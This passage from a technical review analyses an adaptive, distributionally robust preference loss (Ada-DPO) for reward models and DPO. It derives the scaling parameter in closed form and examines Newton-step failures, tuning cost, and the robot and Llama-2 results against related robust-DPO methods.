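| 79% | 0.514 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 81% | 0.486 | 5 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 5 | 10.99 | 2.20 | 4.04 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 5 | 22.98 | 4.60 | 14.64 |

As intended, the adaptive loss gives smaller gaps than the plain loss for weak majorities and larger ones for strong majorities. But the change is abrupt, with the best gap jumping from 0.13 to 7.25 when the majority's share rises from 79% to 81%. Under reinforcement learning with β = 1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.1 and the second by about 1,400. Developers can move the jump by changing ρ. It comes at a share of about 95% for ρ = −0.2 and 71% for ρ = −0.6.

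The quadratic version removes the jump. It replaces ρ₀τ in the loss with ρ₀τ²:

−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρ₀τ² − τ log 2

After the same substitution, the average loss is ρ₀τ² − (log 2 − H(p))τ, a curve with its minimum at

τ = (log 2 − H(p)) / (2ρ₀)

or at τ₀ if that is larger. This is Proposition 3.2. The numerator is the KL divergence of the vote from an even split, so τ grows smoothly as the majority does. It can never exceed log 2 / (2ρ₀), which is 3.47 for ρ₀ = 0.1, so this version doesn't need τmax.

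### The DPO version

In DPO, Δ is β times the change δ in the log-odds of the two answers. Hong and colleagues absorb β into the other constants, which gives the Ada-DPO loss:

−τ log σ(δ/τ) + ρτ

The plain DPO loss is −log σ(βδ), so 1/τ takes the place of β, and each pair in effect has its own β. A τ of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10, and a τ of 4 to a β of 0.25.

### One label per pair

The two propositions assume that p is known, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't in practice. They don't give a formula for τ when a pair has a single label, but it can be derived from their loss.

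Write u for Δ/τ. Differentiating the adaptive loss with respect to τ gives

−log σ(u) + u(1 − σ(u)) + ρ

Because log(1 − σ(u)) = log σ(u) − u, the first two terms add up to the entropy of σ(u). The slope in τ is therefore

H(σ(Δ/τ)) + ρ

As τ grows, Δ/τ moves towards zero and the entropy rises, so the slope changes from negative to positive at a single point. Let u* be the positive number for which H(σ(u*)) = −ρ. The best scaling parameter is then

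τ = |Δ| / u*

or the nearer bound if this falls outside the range from τ₀ to τmax. For ρ = −0.5, u* is about 1.39. A gap of 2 gives τ = 1.44, and so does a gap of −2.

The adversary's gain from shifting weight is proportional to the gap, so the penalty that holds it at an 80/20 split must grow in the same proportion.

Substituting the best τ back into the loss leaves a function of Δ alone. With the same settings as before, it has these parts:

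| Reward gap Δ | Best τ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −6.94 | 5 | −5 log σ(Δ/5) − 2.5 | −(1 − σ(Δ/5)) |
| −6.94 to −0.14 | −Δ/1.39 | −0.80Δ | −0.80 |
| −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.1 | −0.1 log σ(10Δ) − 0.05 | −(1 − σ(10Δ)) |
| 0.14 to 6.94 | Δ/1.39 | −0.20Δ | −0.20 |
| Above 6.94 | 5 | −5 log σ(Δ/5) − 2.5 | −(1 − σ(Δ/5)) |

The curve is logistic near zero, straight on either side, and logistic again for very large gaps. The slopes of the straight parts, 0.20 and 0.80, are the smallest and largest weights the adversary can choose under the KL limit.

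| Reward gap Δ | Slope of adaptive loss | Slope of plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.881 | −0.99995 |
| −2 | −0.800 | −0.881 |
| −0.1 | −0.731 | −0.525 |
| 0.1 | −0.269 | −0.475 |
| 2 | −0.200 | −0.119 |
| 10 | −0.119 | −0.00005 |

On correctly ranked pairs, the plain loss is steeper up to a gap of 1.39, and the adaptive loss is steeper beyond it. If a single pair's gap starts at zero and grows in small steps proportional to the slope, the adaptive loss takes 1.7 times as long as the plain loss to reach a gap of 1, but only about a sixth as long to reach a gap of 5. For a pair with one label, neither loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap.

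Hong and colleagues describe the same contrast and illustrate it by plotting their loss and its slope against the reward gap alone. They therefore treat the loss as a fixed curve in the plot, although they still describe τ as something the model learns for each pair.

The fixed curve also reproduces Proposition 3.1. Suppose a share p of the labels favour A and the gap lies on the straight part of the curve, between 0.14 and 6.94. Labels for A have a slope of −0.20 and labels for B a slope of +0.80, so the average slope is 0.80 − p. The gap therefore shrinks to the logistic part near zero if fewer than 80% of the labels favour A, and grows to the outer part if more than 80% do. The jump in the best gap comes from the shape of the curve and doesn't require a separate parameter for each pair.

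The quadratic version reduces to a fixed curve in the same way. The derivative of the loss with respect to τ is H(σ(Δ/τ)) + 2ρ₀τ − log 2, so the best τ again depends only on the size of the gap. The curve has no straight part, and with ρ₀ = 0.1 its slope is −0.19 at a gap of 1.50 and −0.10 at a gap of 4.04.

### What the scaling parameter can detect

Because τ is a function of the reward gap, it adds no information about the pair. If the model gives two pairs a gap of 2, both have τ = 1.44 and a slope of −0.20, even if one annotator barely had a preference and the other had a strong one. τ can also be large when the model disagrees with the annotator. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by 6, τ is 4.32, close to the upper bound.

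Each time the training algorithm processes a pair, it resets τ to 1 and recomputes it from the current gap, so τ does not accumulate information over time. Even if the Newton steps stop before reaching the exact minimum, the result depends only on the gap and the shared settings.

Statisticians have long known that this kind of reduction is possible. *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2017) uses an equivalence established by Black and Rangarajan between giving each data point its own weight and using a single robust loss. In one case, a data point with error x has a weight z between 0 and 1, and its loss is

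½x²z + z log z − z + 1

The best weight is z = exp(−x²/2), which gives a loss of 1 − exp(−x²/2). Each point has its own weight, which depends only on that point's error.

There appears to be no published derivation of the fixed curve for the adaptive loss, and no rebuttal of one.

Hong and colleagues present evidence that τ tracks preference strength. In a simulated robot task, the average τ rose with the true difference in reward. In a summarisation task, τ was higher for pairs on which annotators had recorded more confidence. But τ never falls as the model's reward gap grows, so these results show that the model's gaps were larger for stronger preferences. A model trained with the plain loss can also learn this from other, similar pairs. τ also loses some of the information in the gap, because about 40% of the summarisation pairs were at the upper bound and had the same τ whatever their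 gaps.

Two examples from the summarisation task fit the formula. In one pair, the rejected summary repeats the word "obnoxiously" over and over, and Ada-DPO gave the pair a gap of 30.4 and τ = 4.0. In the other, the two summaries are nearly identical, with a gap of 0.031 and τ = 0.1. Under the best settings that Hong and colleagues report for this task (ρ₀ = 0.1, τ₀ = 0.1 and τmax = 4), τ is at its upper bound for every gap above 3.77 and at its lower bound for every gap below 0.094.

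The first of those gaps was about 980 times the second with the adaptive loss, and 2.9 times with plain DPO. Without strength labels, the adaptive loss therefore exaggerated a difference that plain DPO had also learned.

A scaling parameter could add information if it depended on something other than the gap. Hong and colleagues mention methods that train an extra network to predict each input's temperature, a number that divides a classifier's outputs. Such a network could in principle learn from the text that people's judgements vary more for poems than for factual answers. Hong and colleagues also cite a proposal to use different losses for open-ended and closed questions, but object that someone would have to label each question's type.

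### Why a different curve could still help

The adaptive loss changes the fixed link between choice probabilities and reward gaps, but it doesn't supply the information about preference strength that binary labels lack. Hong and colleagues argue that when two rewards are close, a slight change in some feature of an answer may shift people's preferences sharply, and that the Bradley-Terry curve rises too slowly to capture this. With τ₀ = 0.1, the adaptive curve rises ten times as fast near a reward gap of zero.

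The rest of the curve is hard to defend as a model of choice. The predicted share of people who prefer the better answer reaches 80% at a gap of 0.14, stays there until the gap is 6.94, and then rises slowly. If 80% of people prefer one answer, all the gaps in that range fit the votes about equally well.

The best defence of the curve is that its rewards may train a better policy, even if it describes human choices less well. In the earlier example, annotators prefer answers that cite a source in 90% of pairs and answers that open with a greeting in 60%. The plain loss gives these features rewards of 2.20 and 0.41, and the adaptive loss gives them 10.99 and 0.04. Developers can adjust β to offset the larger scale. The plain rewards with β = 1 multiply the policy's odds of citing a source by 9 and its odds of opening with a greeting by 1.5, while the adaptive rewards with β = 5 multiply them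 by 9 and 1.01.

The policy then learns to cite sources and almost ignores greetings. This helps if the 60% majority is mostly noise or reflects a difference that hardly matters, but it loses value if greetings are a real, modest improvement. The adaptive loss also strengthens any near-unanimous preference, whatever the stakes. A 99% preference for a text without a typo gets the same gap, 22.98, as a 99% preference for accurate over dangerous medical advice.

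Developers can also adapt the curve to the task by choosing ρ and τmax according to how well the trained policy performs. This tuning can add useful information about the dataset as a whole, but not about which individual preferences are strong.

Liu and colleagues compared eight losses by how well the reward models ranked answers, not by how well those models trained a policy, so their comparison doesn't test this defence.

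### Robustness to shifted or noisy data

DRO usually protects a model against differences between its training data and the data it is later used on. Hong and colleagues use the mathematics of DRO for a purpose they call "orthogonal to distributional robustness".

Most robust versions of DPO consider changes to the whole dataset. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a shift in the prompts and limits the adversary's shift by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities). *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against a shift in preferences. In such methods, a pair's weight depends on how its loss compares with other pairs' losses, whereas in the adaptive loss τ depends only on the pair's own gap.

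Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned with wrong labels. They found that swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 40% of pairs made DPO perform much worse. Their method, Dr. DPO, gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(Δ) raised to the power 1/β′, where β′ is a constant that the developer chooses. With β′ = 1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 has the same influence as one it ranks correctly by 3. Under plain DPO, it would have 20 times as much. The Dr. DPO formula maximises the average log-likelihood over nearby distributions, so it favours pairs that already fit the model, although Wu and colleagues call it a worst-case objective. This is useful when the labels that don't fit are wrong, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that the model has yet to learn.

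Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that an adversary with power over the whole dataset can put weight on very unlikely prompts and answers, which makes training too cautious. Like Hong and colleagues, they give each pair its own adversary. But theirs starts from a measured preference probability q for that pair, such as a share of votes, instead of an even split. It can move q against the model's current ranking by up to

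√(c q(1 − q))

where c sets the limit. With c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the adversary can lower the target to 0.81, which reduces the best gap from 2.20 to 1.42. With q = 0.6, it can move the target past 0.5, so the best gap is zero. With a single label, q is 1, the adversary cannot move it, and the method reduces to plain DPO. It therefore treats pairs differently only when developers have information about each pair's choice probability.

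*TPO* (2026) combines protection against shifts in preferences, prompts and the mix of groups in the data. For shifts in preferences, it derives a closed-form penalty on positive gaps and adds it to the DPO loss, so the gap no longer grows without limit. If the penalty is c times the gap Δ, the gap for a pair with one label stops growing when 1 − σ(Δ) = c, or Δ = 2.20 for c = 0.1. Because c is the same for every pair in a group, a slight preference and a strong one have the same best gap.

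## What does the distributionally robust loss cost, and what did it gain in tests?

The adaptive loss adds almost no computation to training, but it gives developers extra settings to tune. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and a language model. Robots trained with it earned more reward in every reported comparison. For the language model, the only gain reported as a number is small enough to be due to chance.

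### Finding τ for each pair

Each time training reaches a pair, the algorithm looks for the scaling parameter τ that minimises −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, where Δ is the pair's current reward gap. This is a convex function of one variable, so it has a single minimum. Hong and colleagues use Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the function at the current τ and jumps to the parabola's lowest point:

new τ = τ − slope / curvature

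With u = Δ/τ, the slope in τ is H(σ(u)) + ρ, where H is the entropy, and the curvature is u²σ(u)(1 − σ(u))/τ. The search always starts at τ = 1. If a jump lands outside the range from τ₀ to τmax, the algorithm moves τ to the nearer bound. For Δ = 2 and ρ = −0.5, the search goes as follows.

| Step | Current τ | Slope | Curvature | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.135 | 0.420 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.32 | −0.028 | 0.257 | 1.43 |
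| 3 | 1.43 | −0.002 | 0.217 | 1.44 |

After the third step, the result matches the exact answer to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues took three steps per pair in the robot tasks and five in the language tasks.

The network update then treats τ as a constant, although τ depends on the gap. This causes no error when τ exactly minimizes the loss, because a tiny change in τ at the minimum leaves the loss unchanged.

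Hong and colleagues say that convexity guarantees a nearly optimal τ, but full Newton steps can overshoot even on a convex function. With Δ = 0.7, ρ = −0.5, τ₀ = 0.1 and τmax = 5, the first step takes τ from 1 to 0.1, the second takes it to 1.20, and it then alternates between those two values. The optimal value is 0.50. Stopping after three or five steps leaves τ at 0.1, where the loss has a slope of −0.001 with respect to the reward gap instead of −0.20, so the pair has almost no influence on training.

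With these settings, the failure affects gaps between about 0.64 and 0.79. It doesn't occur with Hong and colleagues' best settings for summaries. With their best settings for the HalfCheetah robot, it affects gaps from about 0.7 to 1.5, if their code follows the equations in the paper. The correct slope there is only −0.05, so the harm was probably limited. Computing τ directly as |Δ|/u*, the closed form from the previous section, would avoid the problem and remove the loop.

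### Computing cost

Each Newton step takes roughly a dozen arithmetic operations, so five steps take a few dozen. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 10¹³ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters and a pair of answers totalling 250 tokens. The Newton steps therefore add less than one part in 100 billion to the computation.

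The algorithm also needs no storage for τ, because it computes each value afresh.

Hong and colleagues call the added computation negligible. They report that one robot model took about four hours to train on CPUs and one language model about two hours on eight A100 GPUs. They don't compare training times with and without the loop, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

DRO over a whole dataset is harder to compute. Its adversary has a weight for every example, and the weights must add up to 1, so each one depends on the losses of all the other examples. Kim and colleagues, whose lightweight method also gives each pair its own adversary, say that the dataset-level problem can be intractable and that existing methods often solve only an approximation of it. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* explains that a common approach, alternating between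 improving the model and improving the adversary, is difficult here because the adversary is a data distribution with no parameters to adjust. The paper instead uses known links between robustness and regularisation to derive approximate losses. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* handles shifts in prompts with an algorithm that works on small batches. The adaptive loss avoids these difficulties because each pair's adversary has only two weights.

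The loss also doesn't need strength labels. Kaufmann and colleagues note that asking annotators for explicit strength takes extra effort. Asking them to state a payment adds little time per pair, but measuring agreement takes many more judgements. Three extra votes on each of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons would add 194,496.

### Tuning cost

The adaptive loss has three settings that the plain loss lacks: the two bounds on τ, and ρ, which equals ρ₀ − log 2 and controls where τ falls between them. Hong and colleagues fixed one bound, τ₀, at 0.1 for all five tasks. They searched over the other bound and ρ, along with the learning rate and, for the robot tasks, the number of passes over the data. If they tried every combination they list, the searches had these sizes.

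| Task | Combinations for the baseline | Combinations for the adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah and Ant, each | 12 | 72 |
| Hopper | 3 | 18 |
| Summaries | 16 | 64 |
| Dialogue | 9 | 36 |

The baseline is the plain loss on the robot tasks and DPO on the language tasks. DPO's hyperparameter search includes β, while the adaptive version has no separate β to tune. At two hours on eight GPUs per model, the search for the summarization task would take 256 GPU-hours with DPO and 1,024 with the adaptive loss.

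Hong and colleagues report that ρ matters most of the extra settings, and they chose it by a careful grid search. Smaller values often worked better, but the best ρ₀ was 0.1 for Ant and Hopper and 0.5 for HalfCheetah. In their idealised analysis with known choice probabilities, τ jumps from its lowest to its highest value at a majority of 72% when ρ₀ is 0.1 and 95% when it is 0.5. This difference between tasks is large enough that a developer can't safely copy ρ from another project.

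The quadratic version of the loss has no τmax, which makes its search smaller, but developers still have to choose ρ₀.

### Simulated robots

The robot tasks use PyBullet, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper are simulated bodies that have to learn to move, and a program measures the true reward at each moment. A policy's return is its total reward in one episode.

Hong and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model in alternation. The current policy moved the robot, the program compared moments from the recording by their true reward, and a small network learned a reward from those comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then improved the policy with the learned reward. Each setting had 10 runs of 3 million time steps, each with a different random seed.

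The best setting for each loss was picked in two ways, once by the policy's true return and once by the reward model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs. The second way is more realistic because developers usually can't measure the true reward.

| Task | Chosen by | Return, plain | Return, adaptive | Gain | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 2,724 | 2,875 | 5.5% | 89.1% | 89.5% |
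| Ant | Return | 2,918 | 3,177 | 8.9% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Hopper | Return | 1,325 | 1,692 | 27.7% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| HalfCheetah | Accuracy | 2,621 | 2,865 | 9.3% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Ant | Accuracy | 2,751 | 3,009 | 9.4% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Hopper | Accuracy | 745 | 1,135 | 52.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

The adaptive loss has the higher return in all six rows. It also had the higher return in all six comparisons, by 1.7% to 28.8%, when Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with segments of 25 time steps instead of single moments. When they sorted the 10 runs for each loss from worst to best, the adaptive loss was ahead at every percentile on all three tasks, so a few lucky runs don't explain the result. The overall scale of the rewards probably doesn't explain it either, because their version of PPO normalises its estimates of how good each action is, which largely cancels any factor common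 to all the rewards.

The unequal searches are a bigger concern. If the settings' scores differed only by chance, the best of 72 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.75 standard errors on average, and the best of 18 would beat the best of 3 by about one. The tables don't include standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain this could explain. The plain loss may also have needed a wider search. On HalfCheetah, its best setting used the highest learning rate and the largest number of passes tried, so still higher values might have done better.

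Hong and colleagues also claim that their adaptive loss aligns the reward model better with the policy, because returns fall less when they choose by accuracy. The returns support this only in part. On HalfCheetah, choosing by accuracy lowered the return by 104 points with the plain loss and by 10 with the adaptive loss. The drops were 167 and 168 on Ant, and 580 and 557 on Hopper. With the longer segments, the adaptive loss had a larger drop than the plain loss on HalfCheetah (81 points against 11) and smaller drops on the other two. Choosing by accuracy still gave better policies with the adaptive loss, but mostly because its policies were already better.

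### What the robot tests can show about strength

The robot labels apparently contained no noise. Hong and colleagues describe labelling every pair in a batch by its ranking under the true reward and don't mention adding noise. Without noise, every choice probability is 0 or 1, even when two moments differ only slightly. By their analysis, the best τ would then be at its upper bound for every pair.

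On Ant, about 60% of pairs reached the upper bound, and about 10% ended at the lower one. The low values reflect small learned gaps. They can't reflect disagreement among judges, because a single judge labelled every pair and did so consistently. A small network may be unable to tell two similar moments apart, which would make some error-free labels look inconsistent, and the adaptive loss may help by pushing less on such pairs. That would be a benefit, but it doesn't show how the loss would handle labels from people who are unsure or who disagree.

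The loss should help partly by giving strong preferences larger gaps, which requires τ above 1. But the settings that gave the highest returns for Ant and Hopper had τmax = 1, which raises another doubt about the explanation. With that bound, the adaptive loss is never steeper than the plain loss on a correctly ranked pair, so it gives no extra push towards wide gaps.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless report that on Ant, the adaptive loss produced larger gaps than the plain loss for strong preferences and smaller gaps for weak ones. If their plot comes from the same settings, the larger gaps probably have a cause other than the loss. The adaptive model made five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the plain model made one pass at 0.0005.

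The quadratic version reached a return of 3,117 on Ant, which is 6.8% above the plain loss and slightly below the first version.

The paper gives two different accuracies for the plain loss in this comparison. The main results list a return of 2,917.81 with an accuracy of 85.57%, while the results for the quadratic version list the same return with 90.08%. The second figure is also higher than 87.93%, the accuracy of the plain-loss model that Hong and colleagues chose for being the most accurate. They may have averaged accuracy over different periods, or one figure may be a mistake. Neither the published NeurIPS version nor the earlier preprint explains the difference. The returns are unaffected, but the quadratic version's accuracy of 90.66% is either 0.6 or 5.1 points higher than the plain loss's, depending on which figure is right.

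### Summaries and dialogue

For the language tasks, Hong and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2 7B. They first trained it to imitate good answers, then trained copies on human preference pairs using four different losses: DPO, its adaptive version (Ada-DPO), IPO and SLiC-HF. The summarization task used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. The dialogue task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two replies.

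A language model judged each trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. To reduce bias toward whichever answer comes first, the judge compared each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as a win only if the judge preferred it both times. The published paper names Claude 3 as the judge, but the preprint names Claude 2 and has the same dialogue scores, so one version must be wrong about the judge.

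Ada-DPO had the highest win rate of the four methods on both tasks, and its accuracy on held-out preference pairs was similar to that of the others. Ada-DPO also beat DPO when Hong and colleagues chose models by accuracy instead of win rate. They show these win rates as bars without numbers, and give exact figures only for the quadratic version on dialogue.

| Loss | Win rate | Accuracy on preference pairs |
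|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.38% | 54.39% |
| Quadratic Ada-DPO | 56.00% | 53.56% |

On 800 prompts, these win rates correspond to 427 and 448 wins, a difference of 21. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference of 2.6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Using the same prompts for both models probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but each language model was trained only once, so these figures do not account for variation between training runs.

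Hong and colleagues picked the model with the highest win rate and then reported that same win rate, which adds to the uncertainty. If settings differed only by chance, the best of 36 dialogue settings would beat the best of 9 by up to about one point. This estimate applies to the first version of the loss. The quadratic version needs a smaller search, so it should gain less from selection.

The accuracies are also low. The dialogue models' reward gaps had the right sign only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A τ that depends only on the size of such gaps is unlikely to be a good guide to how strongly people preferred one reply to the other.

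### Does τ follow preference strength?

As the previous section explained, the average τ rose with the true reward difference on Ant and with annotators' confidence on summaries, but this shows only that the learned gaps rose too. One could make the same kind of plot from a plain-loss model by dividing its gaps by u* and limiting the results to the same range. A more useful test would check whether τ predicts strength among pairs with the same learned gap, but it can't, because the formula gives those pairs the same τ.

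On summaries, the loss also separated pairs only weakly by annotators' confidence. The average τ for the four confidence levels ran from roughly 3.0 to 3.6, although τ could range from 0.1 to 4. Some overlap is natural because confidence is an imperfect measure of preference strength, but the loss is supposed to give ambiguous pairs a small τ, and even the pairs on which annotators were least confident had an average near the top of the range.

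### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, independent tests of the adaptive loss are hard to find. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss it in an appendix, where they liken it to the way a plain Bradley-Terry model learns strength implicitly. They left it out of their simulations, which would have suited a direct comparison because the true utilities are known. The simulations compared ResponseRank with the plain loss, a regression on response times, and variants that shuffled the times or ignored the grouping.

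Despite the similar name, *AdaDPO* (2026) describes a different method from Ada-DPO. AdaDPO multiplies the β of the chosen answer by a ratio that changes during training and can't exceed 2. The paper's experiments compare this method with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they aren't evidence about Hong and colleagues' loss.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to giving each pair its own scale. It divides DPO's reward gap by a scale that a small added component predicts from the prompt, or from the prompt and both answers. In the main version, training fits this component to predictions on held-out pairs and then freezes it. Two pairs with the same current gap can therefore have different scales, which isn't possible with τ. The paper compares several ways of learning the scale with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but notes that they differ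 in several respects at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice.

A direct test of the adaptive loss would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train reward models on the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs with the plain loss, the adaptive loss and Wang and colleagues' scaled loss, trying the same number of settings for each. They could choose the settings on one set of pairs and measure the results on another, over several seeds. Because people graded how strong the preference was in each pair, they could also check whether the adaptive loss's reward gaps follow those grades more closely than the plain loss's do. They could then train a policy on each reward model to see whether any difference affects the policy.
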